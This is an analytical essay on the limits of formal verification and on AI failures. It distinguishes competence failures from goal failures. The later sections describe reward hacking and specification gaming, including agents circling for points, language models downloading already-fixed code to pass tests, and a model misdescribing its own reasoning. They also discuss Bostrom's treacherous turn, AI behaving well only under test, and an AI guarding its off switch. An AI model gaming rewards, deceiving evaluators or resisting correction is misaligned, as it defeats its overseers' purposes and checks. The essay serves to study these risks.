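A compiler translates source code into instructions that a machine can run, so an error in a compiler can break a correct program. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) describe Csmith, a tool that generates random but valid C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the majority's, that compiler was probably wrong. This method could miss an error that all the compilers shared, but the team never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

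Over three years, researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of GCC, a widely used compiler, mistranslated a comparison of 1 with 255, so the finished program treated 1 as the larger number.

The team also tested CompCert, a compiler whose developers had proved that its main translation steps preserve a program's meaning. They found six errors in its first stage, which the proof did not cover. In one, CompCert got a comparison wrong because it treated a signed number as unsigned. Two more errors came from an incomplete description of the target processor, which left out a limit on the size of certain numbers. But the team found no mistranslations in the verified middle part, where all the other compilers they tested had bugs, despite the equivalent of six years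 of testing on one processor. After the reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the first stage.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found a similar pattern in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. In a distributed system, several computers cooperate, often by keeping copies of the same data, and have to cope when messages go missing or a computer fails. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research prototypes with verified cores (IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar) and found 16.

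| Where the bug lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified core to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept an incorrect program |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to carry out each request only once |
| Protocols, the rules for keeping the computers consistent | 0 | None |

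The absence of protocol bugs is impressive, because protocols are hard to write correctly and the researchers found many such bugs even in mature unverified systems. Most of the other bugs came from false assumptions about what surrounded the verified core. Chapar's core relied on the network not to lose or duplicate messages, but the real network could deliver an old update twice, and the server would then overwrite newer data with it. In Verdi, even verified code could crash by running out of memory, because the proof did not cover memory use.

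The gap in IronFleet's specification is more worrying for anyone hoping to prove an AI safe, because experts on distributed systems disagreed about what a standard technical term required. The program included protection against carrying out a request twice. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this protection by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. If the requests had been bank payments, the altered program could have paid someone twice. The developers replied that they knew of the omission, and that their understanding of "linearizability", the standard property they had set out to prove, did not include this protection.

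Programmers can also introduce errors when they turn a verified design into working code. Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, makes this point about Raft, the protocol Verdi uses, in *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*. It grants that programmers would make many more mistakes without a formal specification. But it says that specifications are rarely complete, and that code is only as sound as the assumptions of the people or language models that write it.

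In these systems, verification made the parts it covered much more reliable, and the remaining errors were mostly in the assumptions around them. But those parts were small compared with what an AI system has to deal with, and their developers could say fairly exactly what they wanted.

### The dispute over proving friendliness

Goertzel had doubted anyone could prove that a realistic AI would be friendly, and readers of the forum LessWrong debated the question. Supporters of proof wanted to prove that if the computer's transistors worked properly, the AI would always *try* to be friendly. Such a theorem would cover how the program chooses its actions, which happens inside the computer, but not how those actions turn out, so an AI that satisfied it could still do harm by mistake.

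*Technical definitions of FAI*, a message from an earlier mailing list, defines friendliness in the technical sense as an invariant, a property that stays the same through every change. People would have to prove that an AI keeps this property as it repeatedly improves itself. The proof could include the probability of hardware faults, and the designers could require that no single faulty bit destroy the system.

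An invariant is attractive because small risks add up when a system keeps rewriting itself. If each of 1,000 rewrites had an independent 1% chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the goals would have about a 0.004% chance of surviving them all. A proof about the rewriting process would cover every rewrite. One commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* imagines an arithmetic overflow that raises the value an AI places on cheesecake from a thousandth to 10⁵⁰. This is the same kind of error as the one in the absolute-value program, but with much worse consequences.

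Like Legg, critics expected a careful group to lose to less cautious rivals. They also argued that people have always been able to program far more than they can prove. One critic added that the first powerful AI might well learn from rewards, in which case machines would write its goals and internal representations in a form people couldn't understand. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, which discusses the Singularity Institute, warns that a proof of friendliness might contain a mistake. It also predicts that any working AI will stray far from the mathematical theory behind it.

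Supporters replied that programmers should develop a program and its proof together, as CompCert's developers did, rather than write an arbitrary program and then try to prove things about it. They were not demanding certainty. One supporter said that even a 50% chance of success would be excellent, and that the point of asking for a proof was to make designers understand what they were building.

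The critic who expected AI to learn from rewards was largely right about how developers would build it. The supporters' approach therefore can't be applied directly to existing systems. This doesn't refute the supporters, who would say that developers chose a method that makes proof nearly impossible.

### Why the specification is the hard part

Even a perfect method of proof would not determine what to prove. *Technical definitions of FAI* acknowledges that its definition does not settle which invariant to choose. In the comments on Yudkowsky's 2008 essay, one reader called a formal definition of "Friendly" a reasonable minimum requirement, and Tim Tyler asked whom the AI was supposed to be friendly to.

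For a simple machine, the most important part of the specification can be short. The Therac-25 needed a rule that the strong beam never comes on unless the right equipment is in its path. Engineers can measure the beam's strength and the equipment's position, and nobody disputes what the rule means. A rule against harming people is much harder to write, because it needs a definition of harm and a way for the program to recognise it.

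The Uber crash shows why recognition is a problem even when everyone agrees about the aim. Suppose the company's engineers had proved that the car would never drive into anything its software classified as a pedestrian. The software never classified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian, so the proof could have been correct and the car could still have killed her. A better specification would have to define a pedestrian in terms of sensor readings. Nobody knows how to write such a definition by hand, which is why engineers train networks to recognise pedestrians.

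The theorem about an AI that always tries to be friendly has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Researchers would have to define what the AI should value and how it should identify those things in a picture of the world that it learns for itself. If either definition were wrong, a valid proof would only guarantee that the AI kept pursuing the wrong thing as it became more capable.

### Looking inside a trained network

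A trained network has no readable source code for its behaviour. The program that runs it is fairly short and consists mostly of multiplication and addition. Engineers could verify that program as thoroughly as others have verified the CompCert compiler, but they would learn only that the computer does its arithmetic correctly. Whether a language model will help someone attack a hospital's computers depends on the billions of numbers that training produced.

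Researchers can prove some things about small neural networks. In a common design, each neuron passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. A proof may have to consider both cases for every neuron, which gives 1,024 combinations for 10 neurons and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. Verification tools avoid checking most of these individually by ruling out many at once. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used such a tool to prove properties of 300-neuron networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. Large language models are far larger, and it is much less clear what anyone should try to prove about them.

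Interpretability researchers usually can't work out what a network has learned by studying one neuron at a time, because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. One method is to train a second network that describes the first one's activity as a combination of "features", using only a few of the millions available at a time. Researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it, such as passages about Texas. They then trace how features affect one another as the network produces an answer, and test their account by changing some features to see whether the answer changes as they expect.

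Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that the model had learned to associate "Austin" directly with "Dallas" and "capital", but also that its features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model was working out the state as an intermediate step.

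They also studied how the model added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the size of the answer, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the usual school method of carrying the one, which it had not used. An engineer who relied on a model's account of its own reasoning could therefore be badly misled, even if the model was not trying to mislead.

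These discoveries show something about how a network works, but they provide far less understanding than a proof does. The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a short prompt could take hours. The second network also misses part of the original's activity, and that part might contain something important. Even a complete explanation of one answer would not show how the model would behave on a different prompt. For now, interpretability is more useful for finding a particular problem than for showing that a model has none.

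### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a family of methods for getting strong guarantees without first understanding everything inside a network. The methods have three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the AI will meet the specification if the world model is accurate.

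For example, an AI might design a controller for an electricity grid. The world model would be a set of equations for how power flows through the grid, and the specification would require the voltage to stay within certain limits. If the AI supplied a proof that its controller met this requirement, engineers could check the proof without knowing how the AI found the design. The AI would then resemble the opaque proof-searching component that Yudkowsky accepted in 2013.

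*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe. It compares AI with critical infrastructure, which already has to meet high safety standards, and says AI systems may soon be at least as critical to safety. The paper also suggests that AI with safety guarantees could remain competitive with AI that has none. This would make the approach much easier to adopt, because developers could use it without falling behind their competitors, but nobody has yet shown that it is possible for a general-purpose assistant.

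*Provably Safe AI*, a forum post that supports the approach, also points out that systems an AI might attack, such as power grids, phone networks and internet services, are full of security holes. People have known how to prove programs correct since a 1949 paper by Alan Turing, but few have the mathematical skill to do it. Fixing these systems would help against both criminals and an AI trying to gain power, and nobody would have to define friendliness first. One reader took the post to be also seeking guarantees that would still hold for superhuman AI, which is a harder goal.

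Andrew Dickson, a critic of formal verification as an approach to AI safety, objected in 2024 that a proof applies to a mathematical model and not to the world. In his view, nobody has models of biology or society accurate enough to prove that a powerful AI's actions will be harmless. Supporters of formal verification accept that engineers will have to combine proven components in unproven ways for some time. They think this would still be better than current practice, although every unproven part could be a weakness.

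Dickson's objection is weakest for the electricity grid, where engineers have good equations and can measure whether the voltage is within its limits. It is much stronger for an AI that advises a government or writes software for millions of people, because the world model would have to predict how people would respond. Developers could avoid the problem by using AI only for tasks they can model well. That might be the safest choice, but they would give up much of what makes a general AI valuable, and competitors might not do the same.

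### Whether AI-written proofs change the problem

The amount of work it takes has always been one of the main practical objections to verification. The proof for seL4, an operating system core of fewer than 10,000 lines, took about 20 person-years. By 2026, AI systems could write many formal proofs. Writing proofs is an unusually good use for an AI that people don't fully trust, because a small checking program can confirm every step.

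Making proofs easier to produce could therefore greatly improve ordinary software. Engineers could verify more of the connecting code in which Fonseca and colleagues found most of their bugs, and extend proofs to things that developers often leave out, such as memory use. This would not require any progress on friendliness, and it would make the computers around an AI harder to attack.

AI can also help find gaps in specifications. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that disables parts of a program to see whether verification still succeeds. If it does, the specification may be missing something. An AI could try many more such changes and explain the suspicious ones to a person.

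But someone still has to decide which changes are faults. This is easy when a change could make a bank pay the same bill twice. It is much harder to judge whether a proposed definition of friendliness would have acceptable results in situations nobody has thought of, especially if the system understands the consequences better than its overseers do. People could ask an AI to write the definition, but they would then have to check it themselves or trust that the AI had understood and adopted what they wanted, which is what they were hoping to prove.

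## Failing at the task and succeeding at the wrong task

A system has a competence failure when it fails at its task because it lacks skill or contains an error, and a goal failure when it competently does something other than what its designers wanted. A program that provably meets the wrong specification, for example, will reliably do the wrong thing. Both kinds of failure can end in an accident.

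*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both failures in one agent, a program that chooses actions in a simulated world. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing reward for each wrong one. During training, a bot that knew the order often accompanied the agent, so following the bot worked well. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which was a competence failure. When they paired it with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skilfully followed that bot past the obstacles and kept losing reward. An agent that did nothing or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so this agent's skill made its result worse.

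Calling this a goal failure does not assume that the program wants anything. Shah and colleagues treat behaviour as consistent with a goal if the system does the corresponding task well, whatever is happening inside it. They count the system as capable of a task if a better prompt or a little more training would quickly get it to perform well. Engineers can use these definitions to judge roughly whether a model was unable to do a task or was doing a different one.

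### Whether more skill would help

Another way to tell the two failures apart is to ask whether a more capable version of the same system would do less harm or more. A Patriot battery with a more accurate clock would have kept tracking the Scud, so the failure at Dhahran was a lack of competence. The agent that followed the misleading bot would have lost reward faster if it had been better at following, so the problem was its goal.

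The comparison works only if the system's objective and its access to the world stay the same. The Therac-20 and Therac-25 had the same bug, but the Therac-25 did more harm because it had fewer safety barriers, not because it had a different objective.

### A cleaning robot

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical robot whose designers reward it for an office free of messes. The robot might disable its own vision so that it finds no messes, or cover the messes with something it can't see through.

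Suppose, for example, that the designers scatter 100 pieces of dirt in front of the robot's camera, let the robot work for an hour, and give it one point for every piece no longer visible to the camera. They try a weak robot, then one that sweeps twice as fast, then one that can also put a cloth over its camera.

| Robot | What it does | Dirt its camera sees | Reward | Dirt removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
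| Weak | Sweeps slowly | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Better at sweeping | Sweeps fast | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Can also cover its camera | Covers its camera | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Once the camera is covered, sweeping brings no further reward, so the most capable robot gets the highest reward and removes no dirt. The weak robot's problem is a competence failure, which faster sweeping reduces. The flaw in the reward was always there, but it had no effect until a robot could exploit it. Designers who had tested only the first two robots would have found that the reward exactly matched the dirt removed.

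*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives an exact condition for this kind of flaw. A reward is hackable if there are two outcomes, A and B, such that the reward is higher for A but B is worth more to the designers. The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the robot gets one point per room, but its owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 3. If it has time for either the attic and bedroom or the kitchen alone, it will choose the attic and bedroom, though they are worth 2.5 to the owner and the kitchen is worth 3. A robot with few abilities may never have to choose between two such outcomes, but each new ability makes more outcomes possible, which makes it more likely that the reward will be higher for one the owner values less.

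The robot with the covered camera is an example of specification gaming, in which a system scores well on the stated objective while defeating its purpose. A robot can also learn the wrong goal when every reward it received was correct, which is called goal misgeneralization. Suppose an inspector counts the dirt accurately, but dirt is the only kind of small object in the training rooms. The robot may learn to throw away every small object, which earns full marks in training but means it would also throw away an earring. A more thorough robot would lose more jewellery because it would find more of the small objects in a room.

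Designers who keep checking the reward can catch the robot that throws away earrings but not the one that covers its camera. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) points out that a system that games its reward scores highly on it, whereas one that has learned the wrong goal scores poorly. The robot that covers its camera needs a different reward, while the other needs more varied training rooms. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls reward hacking "a practical daily issue" and recommends recording the real measure of success separately from the reward.

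### The boat and the coin

The best-known demonstration of specification gaming comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people would say that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect success in the race. Instead of finishing the race, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

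Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected about 60 such cases when they wrote *Specification gaming* (2020), which attributes this one to rewards for intermediate steps. Such rewards make a task easier to learn, but they can change which strategy is best. Designers can prevent this by taking back the reward for each step forward if the agent reverses it. A boat rewarded this way for its position on the course would gain nothing by going in a full circle.

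This repair works for circling, but not for every gap in a specification. In another of their cases, designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm turned the red block over instead of stacking it.

Langosco and colleagues produced the standard demonstration of goal misgeneralization with CoinRun, a game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, beside a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end.

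The agent might have learned to head for the wall rather than simply to go right. The researchers tested this by making a wall that it could pass through, and it kept going right in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall. But a second network, which had learned to estimate future reward and guided the agent's training, gave its highest values just before the wall. So the two parts of the system had learned different wrong goals from the same correct reward.

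A success rate can make this kind of failure look like partial success. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The difference may reflect only that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour in the test. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew what to vary. Developers of a general system would have to guess which of the many things that never changed during training will change later.

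These demonstrations show that goal failures happen, but they don't show that such failures are common or dangerous. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their own examples to produce the effect. The worst outcome in CoinRun is a missed coin, and a more skilful agent would miss it sooner but do no more harm.

### Experiments that varied capability

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran something close to the imagined comparison between weaker and stronger systems. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations, trained agents on them, and measured what they called the true reward, the result the designer was supposed to want. They made agents more capable mainly by enlarging their networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

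| Simulation | Flaw in the reward | True reward fell as networks grew | Fall was abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed used instead of journey time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Too little weight on health | No | No |
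| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Atari game | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Atari game | Penalty for shooting included | No | No |
| Blood sugar | Health risk used instead of cost | Yes | No |

In one of the traffic simulations, cars on a side road had to merge onto a highway, and the agent controlled some of them. Small networks learned to merge with little disturbance. Larger ones stopped their cars on the side road so that nobody on the highway had to slow down. Stopping a car can raise the average speed even though its driver never gets home. For example, if 20 cars are travelling at 22 metres per second and one stops while the other 19 speed up to 25, the average rises from 22 to 23.75.

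True reward fell with five of the nine rewards, but this count depends on what the researchers decided the designer wanted. In the blood-sugar simulation, larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues counted this as worse because they were measuring cost, but many patients would disagree. The traffic results are more convincing because hardly anyone would want drivers stuck on a side road.

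The Atari results show that more capability does not always make a flawed reward more harmful. One reward encouraged the agent to keep its plane flying as long as possible and shoot as little as possible, although the game gave points for destroying enemies. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints. The flaw did little damage because flying well served both the reward and the real aim. But some agents found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without playing.

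The abrupt falls matter most for safety. In four cases, somewhat larger networks behaved very differently from smaller ones, so a designer who had watched the smaller ones improve would have had little warning. This weakens Clara Collier's argument that the last harmless system will closely resemble the first dangerous one, because two systems of very similar size can follow different strategies. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad behaviour by comparing each agent's actions with those of a small, trusted agent, but every detector they reported in detail did poorly on at least one task.

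Harm can also rise with skill and then fall. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to chop down trees that grew back faster when more of them were standing. At first it rarely chopped one down. Its reward rose as it improved, but in most runs it then cut down every tree and earned almost nothing for a long time. Eventually it learned to stop chopping when trees were scarce. When the researchers made it impossible for trees to grow back once all of them were gone, the agent still cut them all down, and more learning could not correct the mistake.

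### Cases that are hard to classify

Uber's self-driving software did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. This looks like both a lack of skill, because the car failed to predict where Elaine Herzberg would go, and a missing specification, because nobody had specified that pedestrians may cross anywhere.

Overlooking people who cross outside crosswalks can cause either kind of failure. The designers of one imaginary car penalise it for every collision, but build its prediction software on the assumption that people cross only at crosswalks. If the car got better at learning from its observations, it would learn to predict that people cross elsewhere and brake for them. The designers of a second car train it in a simulator that penalises hitting people only at crosswalks. If that car became more capable, it might learn to save time by not braking for anyone else. Both cars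 could have the same accident, but greater skill would make the first safer and the second more dangerous. Uber's car was closer to the first, since it was designed to avoid objects in its path however it classified them.

A program pursuing the wrong goal can also exploit an ordinary bug. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) describes a student project in which programs played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One program evolved to request moves extremely far away, which crashed its opponents and won it the game. The crashes were competence failures that better programming would have prevented. But the winner was gaming its objective, and a more capable version might have found more ways to crash its opponents. A bug that people would rarely trigger by accident is much more dangerous when a program is searching for anything that raises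 its score.

Sometimes a system clearly pursues the wrong goal, but the cause is uncertain. InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store. GPT-3, without this training, only continued the text with more questions, including one about getting away with murder. InstructGPT's greater capability as an assistant made it more useful to a thief. Shah and colleagues suggest that InstructGPT had seen mostly innocent questions in training and had learned to answer everything informatively, which would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness before harmlessness, so the raters may have rewarded such answers. In that case the reward was wrong, and training on more varied questions would not have fixed the problem.

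### From lists of failures to catastrophe

People sometimes skip this classification and argue from the number of failures. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) lists 16 AI failures since 1959 and concludes that "an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X". It also predicts specific failures, such as that joke-writing software will sometimes not be funny and that a robot exploring Mars will fall into a crater.

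The generalization is true of almost anything people use often enough. If a system has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each use, it has a better than 99.99% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 uses. But we can't infer from this what happens when it fails. A joke-writing program that fails to be funny, for example, has not done anything dangerous instead.

Judging by their one-line descriptions, about 11 of the 16 entries in the timeline are competence failures. They include a false warning of nuclear attack, a phone assistant that responded to "call me an ambulance" by calling its user Ambulance, and a champion Go program that lost a game. Four could be argued either way, such as a chatbot that became abusive after talking to people on Twitter. Only one is plainly a goal failure, a 1982 program that was built to make discoveries and found a way to cheat.

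The paper then argues that a general AI can do everything narrow ones can, so it will have all their failures and some worse ones. This doesn't follow, because a system with more abilities can have fewer faults, and we would expect greater ability to reduce competence failures in particular. Today's language models, for example, rarely misunderstand a request for an ambulance. The list is therefore weak evidence that general AI will be catastrophic, and as far as competence failures go, it could even be a reason for optimism.

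Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also see an exponential trend in the timeline, and 10 of its 16 entries are from 2015 and 2016. But many more AI systems were in use by then, and reporters were paying more attention to them. If failures increase tenfold while use increases a hundredfold, each use is a tenth as likely to end in failure. The timeline has no figures for use, so it can't show whether the systems were becoming more or less reliable.

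The prediction of catastrophe depends on a separate premise. Yampolskiy (2018), in *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*, says that a single failure of a superintelligent system may leave no chance of recovery. Adding the claim that every system eventually fails doesn't make disaster inevitable, because the two claims use "failure" in different senses. The timeline counts losing at Go as a failure, but the premise about superintelligence has to mean that the system does something disastrous and gets past every safeguard. A superintelligence could lose many games without doing that. Humanity could recover from every failure in the timeline, so the premise needs other support, such as the arguments about an intelligence explosion.

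Scott and Yampolskiy offer a better reason to expect larger accidents. As systems become more complex, people give them larger tasks, so the same kind of failure has worse consequences. A program that writes a bad joke harms nobody, but one that fails to protect a national power grid could harm millions. This is a good argument about competence failures, similar to the lesson of the Therac-25, and familiar remedies apply, such as giving important tasks only to systems with a backup. But it is no reason to expect a system to work against its operators.

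The better evidence for that worry comes from the examples in these papers that seem least serious. Before the timeline, the 2016 paper mentions a learning program that rode a bicycle in circles around its target, another that paused a game to avoid losing, and a third that repeatedly touched a football to get credit for possession. Scott and Yampolskiy describe simulated creatures whose designer selected them for average speed over the ground. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and got their speed by falling over. These failures hurt nobody, but greater ability could make them worse because they are goal failures.

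Scott and Yampolskiy recognise that behaviour people find cute can be more worrying than an ordinary breakdown, but their classification does not separate the two. They classify failures by who suffers and how, how far people intended the failure, how preventable it was, and when in a product's life the fault arose. The Therac-25 overdoses and the Uber crash get almost the same codes, and no code records whether a better version of the system would have been safer. The public AI Incident Database likewise lists the CoastRunners boat under a broad heading for safety, failures and limitations. Such lists can help engineers prevent accidents, but anyone using them to predict what a stronger AI will do has to sort the entries again.

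### The sorcerer's apprentice

William Uther, an AI researcher who answered questions about AI risk in 2012, thought that problems with AI would look less like *The Terminator*, in which machines set out to destroy humanity, than like the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. The apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop, so it floods the house. Uther found problems of this kind less worrying because the AI would generally not be trying to hurt anyone.

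The comparison describes a goal failure well. The broom is very good at fetching water, and a stronger broom would flood the house sooner. But one reader of the interview objected that Uther had not considered all the ways in which such an AI could go horribly wrong. A flood can drown people even if the broom means them no harm, and the AI in Yudkowsky's Riemann hypothesis example could exterminate humanity without hating anyone.

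Uther also said that an off switch is easy to build and would usually be a simple solution. It would have been enough for the CoastRunners boat, but a broom able to resist correction might guard the switch.

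## When a failure in a weak system predicts failure in a stronger one

The boat that circled a lagoon in CoastRunners could not stop its designers from switching it off. Three conditions must hold for its failure to predict failure in a stronger system that could resist. The same cause must operate in both systems. Greater capability must not remove that cause. And the stronger system must not behave differently when it recognises a test, because researchers would then see no failure even if one were coming.

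The clock error at Dhahran does not meet the first condition, because its cause was in one program's code. A phone assistant that misunderstands "call me an ambulance" meets the first condition, since every later assistant also has to interpret ambiguous sentences. It does not meet the second, since better assistants interpret them better. The boat meets both. Its designers rewarded a score as a proxy for winning the race, designers still use such proxies, and a better player can exploit the gap between the score and winning more fully. Whether the third condition holds depends on the stronger system, and testing is an awkward way to find out because the condition casts doubt on the tests themselves.

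Good behaviour is harder to extrapolate than bad behaviour. A single failure shows that a cause of failure exists, and researchers can then ask whether that cause will persist in a stronger system. A weak system's good record predicts good behaviour in a stronger one only if the stronger system cannot fail in new ways, which no record can establish.

### Conditions that the trials never included

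Yudkowsky raised this problem in a 2013 conversation transcribed by Open Philanthropy, while discussing a system that tries out ways of acting in simulation and keeps whichever worked best. He said that the first real-world use after 10,000 simulated successes is not "an independent draw from the same relevant distribution". He would happily trust the next draw from a barrel after 1,000 good results if the trials were truly independent and identical, and doubted only that this guarantee covered trials from outside the barrel.

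A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a system passes 10,000 trials, which limits its failure rate in similar situations to about 3 in 10,000. Suppose 1% of real situations are unlike any in the trials, and the system fails in half of those. Its overall failure rate could then be about 53 in 10,000, roughly 18 times the limit. Another million trials in the same simulator would lower the limit but still wouldn't test the system in that 1% of situations.

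Jacob Steinhardt thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating the danger. He argued that a system that blindly repeated whatever had worked before would be too fragile to function, so a capable system would have to be robust. He gave the example of the human brain, which keeps working if it loses a part and has no small core that makes all the decisions. Yudkowsky replied that brains are robust mainly to the conditions in which they evolved, with some extra robustness by accident, and that people do badly when surrounded by high-fructose corn syrup. Steinhardt answered that they "don't go that haywire".

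The corn syrup example partly supports both men. People who eat too much sugar can still hold down a job and find their way home, so their abilities still work in changed conditions. But they are also very good at getting sweet food, which helped their ancestors and now makes them ill. An agent can therefore remain skilled while pursuing a goal that no longer serves its purpose, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran expertly past the coin.

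Yudkowsky expected the change to be especially large for a superintelligence, because becoming one would alter many things that had never varied before. Luke Muehlhauser compared the problem to sending a robot to Mars, for which engineers combine statistical tests with proofs and spare hardware. He thought a superintelligence would need far more work, though. Steinhardt disliked the comparison because a Mars rover's designers can rely on an environment with very little in it.

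### When smarter looks safer

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom tells a story in which people draw the wrong lesson from plenty of evidence. AI spreads into cars, industry and weapons, and sometimes causes accidents. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic, and a military drone fires on civilians. Investigators trace the accidents to errors of judgement, which smarter software makes less often. After years of this, people conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is. Developers then test a much more capable system in a closed environment, find that it cooperates, and let it out. But an AI with goals that people would not accept has a reason to cooperate until they can no longer stop it. Bostrom calls its switch from cooperating to openly pursuing those goals a "treacherous turn".

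The early accidents in the story are failures of competence, so they disappear as systems become more capable. The later goal failure stays hidden because the system can tell when to behave well. The accident rate would fall whether the final system's goals were good or bad, so the falling rate is no evidence about those goals.

However, the story leaves out a stage that real development might include. Between systems too simple to deceive anyone and one that deceives everyone, there should be some that try to deceive people and do it badly. If researchers catch these attempts, they will have a relevant failure to study, and smarter systems will no longer look reliably safer.

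Holden Karnofsky wishes AI safety were more like car safety, where a crash test gives a fairly good idea of what will happen in a real crash. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, gives four reasons why it may not be. One is that the AI systems available to researchers may not be advanced enough to do what researchers most need to study, such as deceiving and manipulating people. He compares this to trying to study human medicine with only laboratory mice.

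Another reason is that good test results can have several explanations. If a model gives fewer deceptive answers after more training, it may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when someone would catch it. Karnofsky compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who looked clean because he was unusually good at hiding his drug use. He also worries that an AI might behave well while people have power over it and badly once it has power over them. When Volkswagen programmed its engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests, investigators could measure the same cars on the road, but nobody can safely test an AI by giving it a real opportunity to take over. Karnofsky's last reason is that systems far more capable than people would be unlike anything we have experienced.

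Medical researchers do learn a lot from mice when a disease works the same way in mice and humans. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom use the biologists' term "model organism" for an AI that researchers make misbehave in order to study it. Biologists can compare a mouse with a human patient, but nobody yet has the dangerous future AI, so Golechha and his colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute suggest comparing how the misbehaviour arises. If a weak model learns to misbehave through training that a stronger one might plausibly go through, they expect the two models' internal workings to be roughly similar.

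*Truth and Advantage*, a reply to a draft of Karnofsky's essay, predicts that researchers will be able to produce laboratory examples of the problem, but argues that the main difficulty is that the problem cannot be separated from capability. In its example, an AI learns an inconvenient fact, that the Earth is round. The AI does not need to wait until its operators stop watching. It gets better at working things out from hints until it can work this out too. If dangerous knowledge arrives this way, a weaker system may have behaved well only because it lacked skill, even if it never deceived anyone.

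### The case for practising on weak systems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) argued that researchers could study accidents in ordinary machine learning as examples of general problems, without relying on extreme scenarios. A designer may choose the wrong objective, have the right one but be unable to check it often enough, or train a system on data that do not cover the situations it will meet. None of these problems goes away merely because the system gets better at its task.

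*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly argues that reward hacking is a natural result of compressing what people value into a score, rather than a collection of separate bugs.

So far this prediction has held up well. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Xiaomi trained its language models to repair software, with a reward for passing tests. In some attempts, the models downloaded a version of the program that already contained the fix instead of working it out from the bug report. The developers had noticed a tendency towards reward hacking in early experiments, so they added training data to discourage it and had another agent search their training environments for loopholes until it could find no more. Xiaomi's models can do far more than the CoastRunners agent, but the failure has the same cause. The remedy may not work on a stronger model,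 which might find loopholes that the searching agent missed.

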